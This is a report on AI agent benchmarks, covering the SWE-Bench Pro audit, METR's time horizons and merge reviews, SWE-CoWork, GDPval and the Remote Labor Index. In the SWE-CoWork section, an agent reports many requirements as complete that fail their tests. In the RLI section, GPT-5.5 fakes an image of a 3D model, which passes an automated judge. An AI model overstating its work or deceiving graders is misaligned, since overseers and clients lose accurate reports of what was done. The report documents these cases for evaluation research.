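OpenAI then audited Pro too, in July 2026 according to *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026). OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that an automated filter examined the tasks, their tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. In one review of the flagged tasks, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In a separate review, five engineers checked each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of Pro five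 months after making it.

This 30% is an estimate for all of Pro's public tasks, because the filter screened the whole public set, whereas the 59.4% for Verified applied only to difficult tasks. The 30% estimate could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag.

This audit did look for lenient tests. The engineers chose them as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

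Models can pass broken tasks. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks, but the engineers counted only 482 sound ones, so it must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests were the main problem in only about 69 tasks, so at least about 36 of the broken tasks it passed had a different main flaw. The model may have guessed an unstated requirement, inferred it from the surrounding code or recalled it from training data, though OpenAI found less contamination in Pro than in Verified.

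The same numbers also limit how much broken tasks could have exaggerated progress. Even if models had gone from failing all 249 broken tasks to passing all of them, this would explain only 34 of the 57 points gained. The other 23 points would have to come from tasks the engineers did not find broken. Contamination could account for some of those points, but at least some of the improvement was probably real.

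Ganhotra points out that OpenAI did not publish its verdict on each task, so outsiders can't calculate scores on the sound tasks alone. Ganhotra proposes that every leaderboard publish an audit trail with the review results, checks for leaked answers and a separate score for any cleaner subset. This would be especially useful here, since OpenAI competes on the benchmarks it audits. Neither Verified nor Pro appears in the two autumn launch tables discussed earlier.

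### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to merge

Even a fair test of how code behaves leaves out much of what maintainers look for, such as readable code and adequate documentation. In August 2025, METR's *Research Update* compared automatic grading with human review on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the developers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 of its submissions and found none ready to merge.

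Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the original developers' average of 1.3 hours. These estimates are rough, and the projects have stricter standards than much commercial software. The model is long out of date, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

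In a later, larger METR study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench repositories reviewed 296 AI-written patches (sets of code changes) for 95 tasks in Verified. The patches came from five models released between 2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each patch.

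Maintainers don't always agree with one another, or with their past decisions. To measure this, METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's patches, the model's adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower than under automatic grading. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these only had poor style, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

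The evidence on progress is weaker. The adjusted acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the automatic score. When METR included only models that were the best when released, the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. The move from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved code quality, which automatic grading doesn't measure, so unit tests can miss some progress as well as some failures.

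METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. But METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the automatic tests, covering 27 tasks. They found a valid patch for only one of these tasks, so lenient grading was a larger problem for these models than unfair tests. This result is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many tests are unfair, because an unfair test rejects a valid patch only if the model writes one. OpenAI also chose tasks that a model often failed, while METR checked only a small sample of failed patches.

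*sudo L7* (2026), a newer benchmark, includes some of these wider standards in its grading. More than half of its criteria for passing concern something other than whether the code works. An agent can fail for not warning about a risk or for overstating what it did. The strongest agents pass about half of their attempts.

### What developers ask coding agents to do

Like SWE-bench, the METR studies cover work in which someone has already described the change to be made. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) examines what else developers ask for. The three researchers work at JetBrains, which makes programming software, and analyzed 4,782 sessions in which its users worked with a coding agent. A language model assigned one of 16 types to each of about 14,000 user messages and to each task in SWE-Bench Pro.

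| Type of request | SWE-Bench Pro tasks | Developers' messages |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 54.7% | 18.9% |
| Bug fixes | 39.1% | 25.9% |
| Everything else | 6.2% | 55.2% |

The last row includes requests to explain code, plan a change, review someone's work, reorganize code or run a command. The exact shares are uncertain because three models agreed on only 76% of labels and nobody checked the labels against a large human-labeled set. But labeling errors alone probably don't explain the difference between 94% and 45% for features and fixes.

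However, the table counts messages rather than the work each one requires. An agent may take ten seconds to answer a question about a function and an hour to build a new feature. If the table counted working time instead, features and fixes could make up much more of real use, and Pro would look more representative.

The benchmark's format matches real use better than its mix of tasks does. Users sent only one message in 50.9% of sessions, and three or more in 33%. But the first message averaged only 31 words, whereas a benchmark issue usually describes the goal and constraints in detail.

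Slinko and colleagues tested the effect of the format by splitting 700 Pro tasks into three messages each. This roughly doubled the cost across four models but did not consistently change the success rate. The agents still received every requirement without having to ask, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they cope when information is missing.

The paper also proposes a way to measure how closely a benchmark resembles real sessions. It compares session lengths (*L*), types of request (*T*) and the order in which the types follow one another (*R*). Each comparison gives a similarity *S* between 0 and 1, and the overall score is:

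**Alignment = 100 × (*S*<sub>L</sub> × *S*<sub>T</sub> × *S*<sub>R</sub>)<sup>1/3</sup>**

The score multiplies the three similarities, so a complete mismatch in one makes it 0, however close the other two are. Compared with sessions of three or more messages, the split version of Pro scores 59.6, and adding questions about how the code works raises the score to 77.8. The original version scores 0 only because all its tasks have a single message and the comparison excludes sessions that short.

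Other common requests, such as plans and code reviews, are harder to add because it is unclear how a program could check them. Benchmarks also have no single mix of requests to match. In SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, most of the activity was planning and running commands. JetBrains' figures are good evidence about its own users but may not apply to people who use agents in other programs.

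Other benchmarks cover some of the missing work. *SWE Atlas* has 124 tasks on answering questions about code, 90 on writing tests and 70 on reorganizing code, and combines automatic checks with written grading criteria. *CrossSWE* (Sun, 2026) tests changes that span several repositories, which SWE-bench leaves out. The best of five models, GPT-6.1 Sol, solved 58.5% of the 171 tasks in *CrossSWE*. The most common cause of failure was a mismatch between the changes in different repositories.

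### SWE-CoWork and the missing requirements

In a company, the requirements for a feature are often spread across several people and documents. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) recreates this with 101 assignments, each in a different real repository, and a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a short briefing and must find the remaining requirements, resolve contradictions and write the code.

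These assignments are much larger than typical SWE-bench tasks. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* that the reference solutions add an average of almost 3,000 lines of code across 60 files, and that agents have eight hours. In METR's sample from SWE-bench Verified, the human solutions changed an average of about 17 lines. Knowledge of the important requirements in SWE-CoWork is spread among an average of six colleagues, all played by GPT-5.6 Terra.

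As in SWE-bench, hidden tests determine the result. The table shows the three best of the eleven models. Target tests are those that failed before the change and should pass after it.

| Model | Target tests passed | Assignments fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 (7.9%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 (6.9%) |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 (1.0%) |

To test whether poor communication caused the low completion rates, the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving all the requirements at the start. Neither model fully completed more assignments than before, although both passed about 16 percentage points more of the target tests, with GPT-6 Astra reaching almost 79%.

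Missing information therefore explains many of the failed tests but probably not the low completion rate. Even with a full specification, GPT-6 Astra failed about a fifth of the target tests, including at least one in almost every assignment. Much of the difficulty seems to be implementing a large set of requirements without missing any. Asking questions may still be important, since an agent may need both good information and careful implementation to finish an assignment.

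With only eight of 101 assignments completed, chance could also easily have hidden a real improvement of a few points, though probably not a very large one. Unfair tests could be another cause. OpenAI found them in many Verified and Pro tasks, and one is enough to make an assignment impossible to complete. Supplying the requirements wouldn't help if the tests also checked for something that wasn't in them.

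A closer analysis found that Claude Opus 5.5 usually asked the right person first but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. In 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. In 56% of the failed tests that the researchers could trace to a requirement, the agent knew the requirement but did not implement it correctly.

Opus also reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them (31%) failed their tests. A manager given these reports would have to check all the work to find the unfinished parts. A partial score of 64% can therefore overstate how much work an agent saves, while a completion rate of 7% can understate it, since in some assignments a developer might need only a few minutes to fix the last failure. Xuan did not measure how long such fixes take.

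Results from another simulated workplace are much better, at least for the newest models. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) gives agents a full day of office work with 15 simulated colleagues. A day counts as solved only if the agent completes every required duty and does nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those in SWE-CoWork, because the work is different and the leading models are newer. But they make it unlikely that working with simulated colleagues was enough by itself to keep agents below 8% in SWE-CoWork.

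## Longer tasks in software and METR's time horizons

METR, the organization that had maintainers review agents' patches, also publishes the best-known measure of how agents perform on longer tasks. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the agent completes with a given probability, usually 50%. The longest horizon of any agent has grown from a few minutes in 2023 to about a working week in late 2026. But the tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them, so METR has extended the length of the tasks it tests far more than their variety.

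### How METR calculates a horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method. The version in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks. Some take a person a few minutes, such as looking up a fact online, while others ask for a working function or a trained classifier. The calculation has four steps:

1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock, with generally the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
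2. Each agent attempts every task six times. A program scores the attempts, and reviewers check suspicious ones for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no usable human timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

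The curve gives the chance of success *p* on a task that takes a person time *t*:

**p = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>β</sup>)**

Here *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon for any other success rate *p* as *h* × (1/*p* − 1)<sup>1/β</sup> (METR, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, 2026).

Suppose that an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and that β is 1, so each doubling of task length halves the odds of success.

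| Human time for the task | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 99% |
| 10 hours | 80% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 160 hours | 20% |

This agent's horizon is one week at 50% reliability, a little over a day of work at 80%, and less than half an hour at 99%. METR publishes 50% and 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because those would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

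### Why a one-week horizon does not cover any week of a job

The 40 hours are the time a person would need for the work, not how long the agent runs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The parts of the work must also depend on each other. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task repeated, whereas debugging a complex system is a long task because each fix exposes a new problem.

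At a model's 50% horizon, its chance of success can still vary widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks it always completed could delegate those safely, but the horizon doesn't identify them.

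The people METR timed had also never seen the projects before. METR compares them to new hires or freelancers, who need longer than an employee who already knows the code. A task listed at 40 hours might take that employee much less time, so an agent with a 40-hour horizon can't necessarily do 40 hours of the employee's work.

The largest difference between METR's tasks and most jobs is that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. Kwa and colleagues found that agents did worse on the "messier" tasks in their set. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that these results should have been the headline, since no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Those models are from early 2025 or before, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about current agents. But the objection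 to the headline number still applies to later time-horizon estimates based on equally tidy tasks, and METR's reviews of whether code was ready to merge, described earlier, support it.

### The supply of long tasks ran out

METR's January 2026 revision raised the number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 170 to 729.

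The intervals soon became much wider. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tasks were nearly saturated. When an agent solves almost every task, only a few hard ones determine where its curve crosses 50%, and the crossing point may lie beyond most of them. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

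A month later, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's ability. By then, measurements based on METR's tasks were more likely to underestimate further progress than to overestimate it.

A model's time horizon also depends on which tasks are used to measure it, so a figure such as "38 hours" means little without the name of the task set. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applies METR's method to unusual machine-learning problems and estimates a horizon of about 38 hours for Opus 4.6, three times METR's estimate, and 14.5 hours for GPT-5, compared with METR's 3.6. The growth rates are closer than the horizons themselves, with WeirdML horizons doubling about every five months.

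### The update of November 2026

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, introduces METR's replacement for its original task set. The replacement adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones. According to figures from The Information, repeated in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

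A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year. The two headline figures also fit the earlier measurements. At that rate, time horizons would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to about 46 hours in September, when GPT-6 Astra came out. Progress has been faster than Cotra expected in January, when her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours and she gave only a 20% chance of more than about 40.

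It is less clear that growth has accelerated. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the original chart's doubling time as four months, but it was about seven months, for models released since 2019. METR's January revision had already put the doubling time at 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. The new figure of about 110 days falls between these two.

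The press accounts give no confidence interval for the one-week horizon, which should be taken as only roughly 40 hours. More long tasks should reduce the statistical uncertainty that made the Opus 4.6 interval so wide. But they can't correct errors in the human times, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the new set are estimates. If experts consistently guess that three-day tasks take a week, an agent that can do them will appear to have a one-week horizon.

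### Tasks that depend on judgment

The update also includes tasks without clear, fast feedback. In one, models designed AI evaluations for METR's research, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

The reported results of the design task seem to conflict. Newsroom America, summarizing MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year ago. Faisal gives the same two results and describes the designs as not good enough for METR to use.

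The rating and the verdict on usefulness can both be true if the bar was a minimum standard of quality and METR needed more than that before using a design. In that case, quality would have improved over the year without yet producing anything METR wanted. "Borderline useful" would be a misleading summary because it presents a rating of quality as a claim about use.

Length alone probably doesn't explain these failures. Designing an evaluation may take days, but scoring a single argument is presumably much quicker than a week-long software project. This suggests that agents can have more trouble with a short task that requires judgment than with a long one that has an exact test of success. The evidence is limited because METR used few tasks of this kind, and Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on them to remain hard to establish.

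METR's evaluations of individual models before release show a similar split. In June, Mythos 5 solved software tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize. By September, the tests METR (2026) lists for Claude Mythos 5.1 included a set of conceptual arguments and Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report.

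They also included a constrained version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which success can be measured exactly. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", mainly because of Mythos 5.2's strong result on the speedrun and information from Anthropic. That wording limits the claim to the kind of work where the evidence was strongest.

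### How far the curve can be trusted

Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested one of the method's main assumptions, that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. They used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models, ending with Claude Mythos in May 2026. They replaced the method's straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the models. Their fullest version also estimates a separate difficulty for each task and allows for similarities between related tasks. Overall, it was better than a version of METR's method at predicting results that had been left out of the fitting.

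They found that difficulty barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rose in a nearly straight line elsewhere. A half-hour task is therefore hardly more difficult for an AI model than a two-minute one, and a small gain in ability can move a model's 50% point across the whole range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

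This mostly affects how to interpret earlier progress. METR estimated time horizons of about 3.5 minutes for two versions of GPT-4 and 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, so models crossed the flat range between those releases. Doubling times that include this period probably overstate how quickly underlying ability was improving.

But horizons kept growing quickly above the flat range. They rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every three to four months. That calculation uses only two models with wide intervals, but it makes the flat range an unlikely explanation for the recent growth. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the finding that growth has been exponential.

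Another reanalysis examined the human times. METR treats each one as exact, even when it comes from a few people or from a guess. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in these times through the whole calculation and tried several variations:

- Including the uncertainty widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%.
- Taking account of failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR averages only successful times, which probably favors fast workers.
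- A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A reported 40 hours could then be anything from 17 to 92.
- Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation.

The doubling time is steadier because an error that affects all tasks equally cancels out. If every human time is half what it should be, every model's horizon is also halved, and the growth rate from one model to the next stays the same. An error that grows with task length would not cancel. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, but could not test this without more data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR estimates.

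The check also kept METR's tasks the same, and changing the tasks has had a larger effect. METR's January revision shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new tasks lowered the estimates for GPT-4 and raised those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, which made the trend steeper. METR concluded that the added tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. Changing the evaluation software had less effect. On the new tasks, OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 116 minutes with the old software and 119 with the new.

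### Why METR concentrates on software and AI research

METR chose to focus on software because of the risks it studies. METR's *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025) describes its capabilities work as a search for better predictors of abilities that could lead to loss of control over AI, combined with research on how far AI can automate AI research and development. Agents that could do this research might speed up the development of their successors, so skill at software and machine learning is more relevant to those risks than skill at accounting.

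Under the coverage-bias formula, METR is right to give software a much larger weight than its share of the labor market. But METR's older tasks left out part of its target, AI research, which includes deciding which questions are worth pursuing and what would count as good evidence. The evaluation-design task is closer to that work than fixing a program with a known error is.

In a 2025 follow-up study, METR estimated horizons for other fields and found similar exponential trends but very different lengths. Horizons in mathematics were fairly close to those in software, while horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. The gap for computer use has probably changed a great deal since then, because agents have improved quickly on tests such as OSWorld. METR still expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude, so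 one agent could have a horizon of a week in one field and of minutes in another.

### How people misread the graph

MIT Technology Review called METR's chart "the most misunderstood graph in AI", according to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026). The journalist Thompson quotes Sydney Von Arx of METR, who told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". In its article on the November update, the magazine attributed the frequent misreadings to the complexity of the chart's measures.

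The Star describes three groups that drew conclusions the chart can't support. Some optimists took it as evidence that machines would soon be able to do most of what a skilled person can do. Some people worried about AI safety took it as evidence of approaching catastrophe, and some chief executives changed strategy because they believed AI might replace whole departments. The chart may be relevant to all three conclusions, but it doesn't measure how many jobs AI could take over or how likely a catastrophe is.

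News reports also treat the growth of the horizon as a general rate of improvement. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. In the invented example above, doubling the horizon from 40 to 80 hours would raise the agent's chance of completing a 40-hour task from 50% to 67%, and its chance of completing a 10-hour task from 80% to 89%. Both are real improvements, but a user would hardly call the agent twice as good.

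METR had warned against such readings when it introduced the method. In its announcement, also titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR noted that models at the time could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was unclear how the rapid growth corresponded to real-world effects.

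## Professional work outside software in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

METR's longer tasks are mostly in software. Two other tests cover paid work in many fields: GDPval, from OpenAI, and the Remote Labor Index (RLI), from the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI. The same models score very differently on the two. GPT-5.2 matched or beat professionals on 71% of GDPval's tasks, but only 2.5% of its RLI projects were good enough for a client to accept. The gap probably comes more from the kinds of output each test requires than from the length of the work. RLI scores have since risen quickly, and the best reached 41.3% in November 2026.

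### GDPval's tasks and graders

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose occupations by economic weight. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they looked for the five mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if a language model classed at least 60% of its O\*NET tasks as digital. This gave them 44 occupations, which together earn about $3 trillion a year.

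Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, modeled on their own work, for a total of 1,320. At least three reviewers checked each task. The agent receives a written request and, in about two-thirds of tasks, reference files such as spreadsheets, photos or audio. In one task, it must draw a one-page stage plan for a touring band, showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor. In another, it must prepare a quote for medical equipment from a price list.

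OpenAI published five tasks per occupation and had experts grade models on these 220 tasks. A grader from the same occupation sees the request and the finished work without being told who or what produced it, then ranks the model's version against the professional's. Each comparison takes more than an hour. The grading is not perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes gave its own name. Experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance.

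The usual headline score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with 47.6%. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, and Li and colleagues cite an official score of 83.0% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's September launch table for GPT-6 Astra did not include GDPval. Later models may have a small advantage, since about 5% of the public tasks are set in a period that has since passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, and an agent with web access can now look up what happened.

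Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if the model's work was worse:

**Expected time = *M* + *R* + (1 − *w*) × *H***

*M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its work, *w* its win rate and *H* the time the professional would need alone. *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* averaged 109. GPT-5 took less than five minutes and had a win rate of 39%, so the expected time was about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. With a win rate of 83% and the same review time, the expected time would fall to about 180 minutes. The formula leaves out the consequences of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, but it also assumes that the professional discards every output that loses, even if it needs only a small correction.

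### Replacing the experts with language models

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with language models as judges. Agents attempt the 220 public tasks with a command line and web access. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of these models then compares the agents' work in pairs. Artificial Analysis converts the results into chess-style Elo ratings, in which a lead of *d* points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>).

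In late November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first with a rating of 1866 and Claude Fable 5.2 sixth with 1830. A 36-point lead means that the judges would prefer Opus's work to Fable's about 55% of the time, and the two models' confidence intervals overlap. The ratings don't show how often a model matches a professional. systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2* reports that the June version of the scale put human experts at about 1000, but the current version sets one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600.

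Two other automated graders provide the best evidence on whether such judges agree with experts. One, which OpenAI built for GDPval, agreed with experts 66% of the time, five percentage points less than experts agreed with each other. It agreed with them less often on work by OpenAI's stronger models, possibly because it is based on GPT-5 and models tend to favor their own output.

The Center for AI Safety had more trouble with a judge for RLI. It adjusted the judge to match human grades on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.3% and 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake a picture of a 3D model, and a judge could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model. The judge still ranked the AI models in nearly the right order. Both results suggest that GDPval-AA is more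 useful for ranking models than for estimating how much professional work they can do, although neither comes from a direct test of GDPval-AA's judges.

### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used finished jobs instead of having experts write new ones. The researchers paid freelancers on the platform Upwork an average of $41 for a sample of past work, which included the brief, the input files, the finished product, and the freelancer's report of the hours and price. Of the 550 projects collected, they kept those that were complete and suitable for testing, and added some from elsewhere online. The final set has 240 projects in 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers published only ten of these projects, which probably explains why Wang and colleagues included nine of them in their count of benchmark tasks.

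The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are much higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. For one of the longest, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features.

Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the freelancer's. To pass, the agent's work must satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's did and be acceptable to a reasonable client. Evaluators are meant to forgive small flaws if the freelancer's version had similar ones. Three evaluators vote on each project, and the automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

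The evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is weaker evidence of reliability when almost every project fails. Two people who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. It is more reassuring that the researchers rechecked every project marked as a success, and that they found no wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50.

When the Remote Labor Index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects. These were worth $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value. Agents often submitted incomplete or poor-quality work, such as an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. About 18% of submissions had corrupt, empty or unusable files.

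The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best rate had reached 15.8% by July 2026, for Claude Fable 5. Some of that increase came from better conditions. The original tests limited agents to one hour by default and $30 per project. The newer agents had up to 24 hours, at least $50 and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a separate critic agent reviewed their work and sent it back for revision. The model clearly mattered too, since Fable 5 completed almost twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 with the same tools, though Fable had a larger budget to cover its higher prices.

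The most recent rate is 41.3%, for Fable 5.2, from the Anthropic launch table discussed earlier. At that rate, a client would accept about two in five of its projects.

### The same models on both tests

The table compares GDPval's public tasks with RLI. The RLI scores come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. The last row pairs the official GDPval score for GPT-5.4 with the RLI score for its successor, GPT-5.5.

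| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Range of work | 44 occupations | 23 categories of freelance work |
| Median human time | 5 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Median value | $175 | $200 |
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's work | Acceptable to a reasonable client |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |
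| GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.5 | 83% | 6.3% |

GPT-5.2 ran at a higher reasoning setting on GDPval than on RLI, but this can't explain a 68-point gap. When Li and colleagues raised GPT-5.4 from its lowest to its highest reasoning setting on their benchmark, its score rose by only seven points.

Progress also came at different times on the two tests. Between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, the GDPval score rose by 32 points, while the RLI score rose by less than one point, equivalent to two projects. Most of the progress on RLI came in the second half of 2026, when GDPval scores had little room left to rise. In early 2026, someone who followed only GDPval would have thought that agents could soon match professionals at most office work, while someone who followed only RLI would have seen almost no progress.

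### Why the scores are so far apart

The wording of the two standards probably doesn't explain the gap. A client may accept work that is somewhat worse than a professional's, which would count as a loss on GDPval. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the tasks that GPT-5 lost. They rated about 29% of those submissions as bad or catastrophic, and the rest as usable or better than the human version. If those ratings are right, GPT-5 produced acceptable work on about 80% of GDPval tasks, twice its official score. RLI's standard is stricter than acceptability, because the work must also satisfy the brief as well as the original did. Even so, asking graders only about acceptability on both tests would probably widen the gap.

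Task length is a more obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. On GDPval, models did best on tasks that take a person under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. On RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased. Agents could not do some jobs that are quick for people, such as playtesting a real-time game, but in minutes they finished some digital art that would take a person hours. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 completed only 15 and 20 projects respectively, too few to rule out a modest effect of length. But if length were the main problem, agents should have done far better on RLI's shorter projects.

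Missing context also explains little of the difference, since both tests give the agent everything it needs. It explains more of the gap between these tests and ordinary work. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out what was relevant. Brand and Burnham consider complete instructions more realistic for freelancers than for office workers, who deal with many files, systems and unfinished tasks at once.

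The remaining difference, in fields and file types, probably accounts for most of the gap. RLI consists largely of video, design, architecture and 3D modeling, where an agent has to operate graphical software and notice when something looks wrong. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing. Even on GDPval, 86% of GPT-5's PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors before the researchers improved its instructions. The agents' early successes on RLI were mainly in audio, image generation, report writing and data visualization.

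RLI's selection of projects made this contrast stronger. Mazeika and colleagues excluded content writing and related categories partly because AI could already do many of those jobs. They also excluded back-end programming because evaluators couldn't view the results in a web browser. RLI understates how much freelance work agents can do because it leaves out some of the work they do best.

This argument for fields and file types relies mainly on ruling out other explanations. A direct test would be to give agents written projects of the same length as those in RLI, or short graphical projects, and have the same people grade them all.

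GDPval also shows that covering a wide range of occupations doesn't make a test long or open-ended. Half of its public tasks take a professional five hours or less, although the longest take weeks. Experts rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, and the agent never has to ask a question or respond to feedback. RLI's projects are longer but cover fewer kinds of work, and they also start with a fixed brief and end with a single submission.

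### JobBench and the work people want to delegate

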